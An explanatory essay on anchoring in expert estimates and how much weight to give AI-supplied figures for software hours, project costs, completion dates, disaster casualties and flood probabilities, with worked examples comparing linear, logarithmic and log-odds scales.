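The order and wording of requests can also change an estimate. Developers gave a medium-sized task a median of 195 hours if they had just estimated a large task, and 95 hours if they had just estimated a small one. In another study, people said they could finish about 20 per cent of a project in 20 hours, which implies a total of 100 hours, but 50 per cent in 100 hours, which implies 200. It is therefore safer to ask an expert, and probably an AI too, "How long will this take?" than "How much can you finish by March?"

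### Whether anchoring lasts

*Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation* (Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, 2018) tested whether doing a job corrects an anchored estimate of how long it takes. In Sydney, 93 people compared pairs of two-digit numbers on a screen until they had 400 correct answers. They did this three times and estimated the duration before each round. Before the first round only, some said whether they would need more or less than 3 minutes, and others whether they would need more or less than 20. The researchers hid all clocks and gave no feedback. They paid for both speed and accurate estimates, deducting five cents per second of error from a maximum of 4.50 Australian dollars a round.

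| Average, in seconds | 3-minute anchor | No anchor | 20-minute anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 393 | 577 | 868 |
| Second estimate | 472 | 634 | 809 |
| Third estimate | 520 | 608 | 775 |
| Actual time, third round | 631 | 612 | 659 |
| Third round as people remembered it | 493 | 615 | 793 |

The anchoring index fell from 0.47 to 0.25 over the three rounds. By the third round, the low-anchor group no longer differed significantly from the group without an anchor, but the high-anchor group still did, although people had already spent about 23 minutes on the task when they gave that estimate. The anchor also affected how long people thought the third round had taken when asked afterward, which limits how well experience can correct their estimates. (The last row leaves out ten people who gave implausibly short answers.) One participant who saw the 3-minute anchor estimated 150,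 180 and 180 seconds for rounds that took about 600.

Lorko and colleagues expect that telling people their actual times would remove the effect, but they did not test this. They cite an experiment by König and colleagues in which merely prompting people to assess their own accuracy reduced later errors.

They also conclude that people anchored on their own first estimates. They split the 27 participants who saw no anchor by whether their first estimate was low or high. The low group's median estimates were 330, 430 and 420 seconds, and the high group's were 800, 810 and 710, although both groups worked at about the same speed. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because participants were not randomly assigned to start low or high. Someone who always feels that time passes slowly would give three high estimates without anchoring on the first. A researcher could separate the two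 explanations by having a random half of the participants skip the first estimate, then checking whether their later estimates are closer together than the other half's.

The average time across all participants in one round predicted times in the next round better than participants' own estimates did. Lorko and colleagues found that the average's typical error was 162 seconds in the second round and 128 in the third, compared with 251 and 227 for the estimates. If the errors were independent, the justified weight on the average would be roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The average was unusually informative because everyone did the same task, whereas past software projects resemble the next one much less closely.

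Professional experience and training both reduce anchoring but do not eliminate it. According to Lorko and colleagues, Løhre and Jørgensen (2016), in *Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates*, found that anchors influenced people with longer careers less but still had a significant effect on the most experienced. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, ran experiments with 410 developers and found an anchoring effect of 1.19 standard deviations, or 0.72 among those who had attended a workshop on biases. The workshop helped more than most warnings have, though the remaining effect is close to the average for anchoring experiments.

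### Three officials and one cost estimate

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a Norwegian public agency that invited bids for a software project and announced an initial budget of €25 million. The bids clustered around that figure, but the actual cost was about €80 million. The agency cancelled the project and later restarted it. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen attribute the low bids to anchoring. The bidders also had a commercial reason to stay near the budget, since a company that asks for three times as much will expect to lose. An agency that publishes an AI's cost estimate in a tender risks both anchoring the bidders and giving them a commercial reason to stay near the estimate.

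Inside the agency, suppose three officials estimate the cost of a tunnel and then see an AI estimate of £600 million.

| Official | Initial estimate (£ million) | Final estimate (£ million) | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 750 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1,000 | 800 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1,100 | 850 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1,000 | 800 | |
| Highest minus lowest | 200 | 100 | |

The average has fallen by £200 million and the range has halved, but the only new evidence is the AI's figure, which each official has used once. A minister who sees only the final estimates will think that three officials independently arrived at about £800 million.

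If each official and the AI are typically off by £100 million, with independent errors, a weight of 0.5 on the AI's estimate is right for an official working alone. For the average of all three officials, the right weight is 0.25, which gives £900 million. With a weight of 0.5, the average has a typical error of £58 million, the same as before anyone consulted the AI, but the officials appear to agree twice as closely.

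The size of the disagreement is a reason to doubt those assumptions. If typical errors were £100 million, the officials' average and the AI's estimate would usually differ by about £115 million, but they differ by £400 million. The officials may share an error, or the AI may have left out land, tax or several years of inflation. Someone outside the panel should have checked for these problems before the officials saw the AI's estimate.

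Software teams could have the same problem. In Planning Poker, team members each give an estimate, then discuss and re-estimate until they agree. *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation* (2025) presents AI agents that can join this process, justify their estimates and discuss them with developers. If an agent persuades five developers to adopt a wrong estimate, all five of their estimates will contain the same error. A team can reduce this risk by recording the developers' first-round estimates before anyone sees the agent's.

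For costs like these, the choice of scale makes little difference because all the figures are within a factor of two. The second official's weight is 0.5 in pounds and 0.44 in logarithms. Pounds suit a decision about one budget, where an extra £10 million has to be found whatever the total. Logarithms or percentages suit a record that covers both footbridges and tunnels, because the tunnels would dominate it in pounds.

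### A completion date

A manager started building a computer system 12 months ago and expects to need another 24 months. An AI estimates 12, and the manager changes the estimate to 18. The weight on the AI's estimate is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the months are counted from the start of the project, as 36, 24 and 30. In logarithms, the weight is 0.42 counting from today and 0.45 counting from the start. An office that uses logarithms for dates therefore has to record the date it counts from.

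Measuring timeline errors in months suits decisions about wages, rent and penalties that build up with each month of delay. A logarithmic scale suits comparisons between a two-week task and a two-year project, because a ten-day error is large for the first and small for the second.

The manager may also have to promise a date, which should be later than the median estimate. If the logarithm of the remaining time has a standard deviation of 0.3, an error of about 30 per cent is typical, and long delays are more likely than equally large savings. The manager must then add about 29 per cent to the median estimate to have an 80 per cent chance of keeping the promise. Moving that estimate from 24 months to 18 therefore brings the promised date forward by nearly eight months, from 31 months to 23. If the AI was too optimistic, the manager pays the penalty for all of those months.

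### Casualties

There is no known experiment in which experts estimated casualties before and after seeing an AI's figure, though one may exist in the literature on disaster-response models. Kahn and colleagues note that there is little behavioural research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, in military settings. The cadets in their own study identified aircraft and did not estimate numbers.

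Some findings from other fields probably carry over. Rosbach and colleagues studied pathologists making numerical estimates with a real AI, and its poor estimates probably pulled theirs too. But the pathologists could look at the tissue again, and their answers had to lie between 0 and 100 per cent. An analyst on the first day after an earthquake has little to check an AI's figure against and no such upper limit, so the figure might have more influence. It might also have less, because people give less weight to advice that is far from their own estimate, and early casualty estimates can be very far apart. The direction of the effect is therefore easier to predict than its size.

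How an office asks an AI for such a figure may matter more than which AI it asks. In Epstein's wargame experiment, letting an AI referee set its own target instead of adjusting the rulebook's changed the correlation with the players' odds more than switching models did. Epstein treats this correlation only as a supporting check, and the referees judged the difficulty of actions, not the number of deaths.

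Casualty figures also need a label that explains what they measure. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models make military decisions, assigns 221 civilian deaths to a strike on a residential city. This is the average toll of the three deadliest clearly identifiable events of that kind in a conflict database for 2015 to 2024, which killed 121, 141 and 400 people. The researchers wanted an upper bound for potential harm, and the figure suits that purpose. But a planner who saw only "221" might mistake it for the toll of a typical strike and adjust their own estimate towards it.

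The choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale matters much more here than it did for costs. Suppose an analyst expects 10,000 deaths, sees an AI estimate of 1,000 and revises to 5,500. On the linear scale, the weight is 0.5. On the logarithmic scale, it is ln(5,500 / 10,000) / ln(1,000 / 10,000), or 0.26. To move halfway on the logarithmic scale, the analyst would have to revise to about 3,162, the geometric mean of 1,000 and 10,000.

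| Final estimate | Error if 1,000 died | Error if 10,000 died |
|---|---|---|
| 5,500 | 4,500 too many (5.5 times the toll) | 4,500 too few (the toll is 1.8 times the estimate) |
| 3,162 | 2,162 too many (3.2 times the toll) | 6,838 too few (the toll is 3.2 times the estimate) |

Measuring casualties in persons suits decisions in which each additional victim requires about the same extra resources, such as how many graves to prepare. A logarithmic scale is more suitable when the decision depends on the order of magnitude, such as whether local authorities can cope, the national government must step in or the country needs foreign help.

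An office may need both scales for one decision. If analysts and AI systems tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed number of people, the office should calculate the justified weight in logarithms. The result is a median, but supplies should often be based on the average. Suppose the analyst and the AI are each typically off by a factor of five, with independent errors that are normally distributed in logarithms. Their combined median estimate is 3,162 deaths, but the average of the possible tolls is about 6,000 because the highest ones are so large. The analyst's 5,500 looks like underreliance on the AI when measured in logarithms, yet it is close to the right number for ordering supplies.

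Logarithms also don't work when the toll could be zero, since zero has no logarithm. For a small earthquake, the analyst can first estimate the chance that anyone died, then the number of deaths if someone did.

### Probabilities

An engineer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a flood will wreck a railway line next winter. An AI says 10 per cent, and the engineer revises to 6. The weight is 0.5 in percentage points. On the log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, the weight is

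[ln(0.06 / 0.94) − ln(0.02 / 0.98)] / [ln(0.10 / 0.90) − ln(0.02 / 0.98)] = 0.67

The difference comes from the odds. A 2 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 49, and a 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Their midpoint in log-odds is 1 to 21, or about 4.5 per cent, so an engineer who says 6 per cent has gone well past it. The percentage and log-odds scales nearly coincide around 50 per cent, where a move from 40 to 50 per cent on advice of 60 is a weight of 0.5 on both.

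Percentage points suit decisions about expected losses. Suppose the flood would cost £100 million and a temporary barrier that prevents the damage costs £5 million. The barrier is worth buying if the probability of the flood is 6 per cent, because the expected loss is then £6 million, but not if it is 4.5 per cent. The choice of scale for averaging can therefore decide whether the office buys the barrier. A shift from 20 to 40 per cent would be far larger but would not change the decision, because the barrier is worth buying at both.

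Log-odds are well suited to measuring the strength of evidence, especially for rare events. A change from 0.1 to 1 per cent is less than one percentage point, but it makes the event ten times as likely. The Brier score, which Logg and her co-authors used for the security professionals' forecasts, barely reflects such differences.

With probabilities, the right answer can also lie outside the range between the expert and the AI. Suppose such floods happen in 1 per cent of winters. The engineer raised this to 2 per cent after inspecting a damaged embankment, and the AI raised it to 10 per cent because of a weather forecast that the engineer hadn't seen. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the engineer should apply both in full. The embankment damage roughly doubles the odds and the forecast multiplies them by 11, giving a probability of about 18 per cent. Any average of 2 and 10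 would be too low. If the engineer and the AI had instead read the same documents and judged them differently, an average would make sense. The engineer therefore needs to know what the AI's 10 per cent is based on before choosing a weight.

### How soon an office can check

| Estimate | When the outcome is known | What complicates the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for a software task | Days or weeks | People may work to fit the estimate |
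| Cost or completion date of a large project | Years | The design may change along the way |
| Deaths in a disaster | First counts within days, revisions for months or longer | Counts may define deaths differently |
| Deaths in a military operation | Only if the operation goes ahead | A high estimate may be the reason it doesn't |
| Chance of a rare event | At the end of the period | One outcome is very weak evidence |

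Justifying the weight given to an AI estimate requires a record of past estimates and outcomes, which is easiest to build for software tasks. Even there, an estimate can affect how long the work takes. In the number-comparison task, the anchors had no detectable effect on how long people took, but those people earned more by working faster. Science Norway mentions earlier studies in which people who gave longer estimates also spent longer on the job. They may have correctly seen that the job was larger, or they may have used the extra time because they had it. If they simply used the time, an inflated AI estimate would look accurate afterwards.

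Large projects provide few outcomes to compare with estimates, and offices often learn little from them. Lorko and colleagues point out that planners may move to another project before the first one ends, and that companies often blame delays on the weather or unforeseen risks rather than on the estimate. By the time a tunnel opens, the AI that estimated its cost will probably be obsolete, but the office can save the original documents and test its current AI on them. It can also check parts of an estimate early, such as the price of the first contract or the length of the first stage.

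For disaster casualties, the office should decide in advance which count it will check estimates against. An estimate of 3,000 might look excellent against a count of 2,800 after a week and poor against a count of 9,000 after a year. Military planners have a further problem, because they can only check estimates for the operations they carry out. If they cancel operations with high casualty estimates, they will never learn which of those estimates were too high, and the estimates they can check will tend to be too low.

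Probability estimates take the most cases to check. If the railway line survives next winter, the result favours the engineer's 2 per cent over the AI's 10 per cent by only 0.98 to 0.90, or about 1.09 to 1. It would take thirty similar winters without a flood to favour the engineer by 13 to 1. The office can learn faster by scoring the engineer and the AI on hundreds of short-term forecasts, such as whether a river will pass a certain level this week. But an AI that is accurate about ordinary high water may still be wrong about the kind of flood that destroys a railway.
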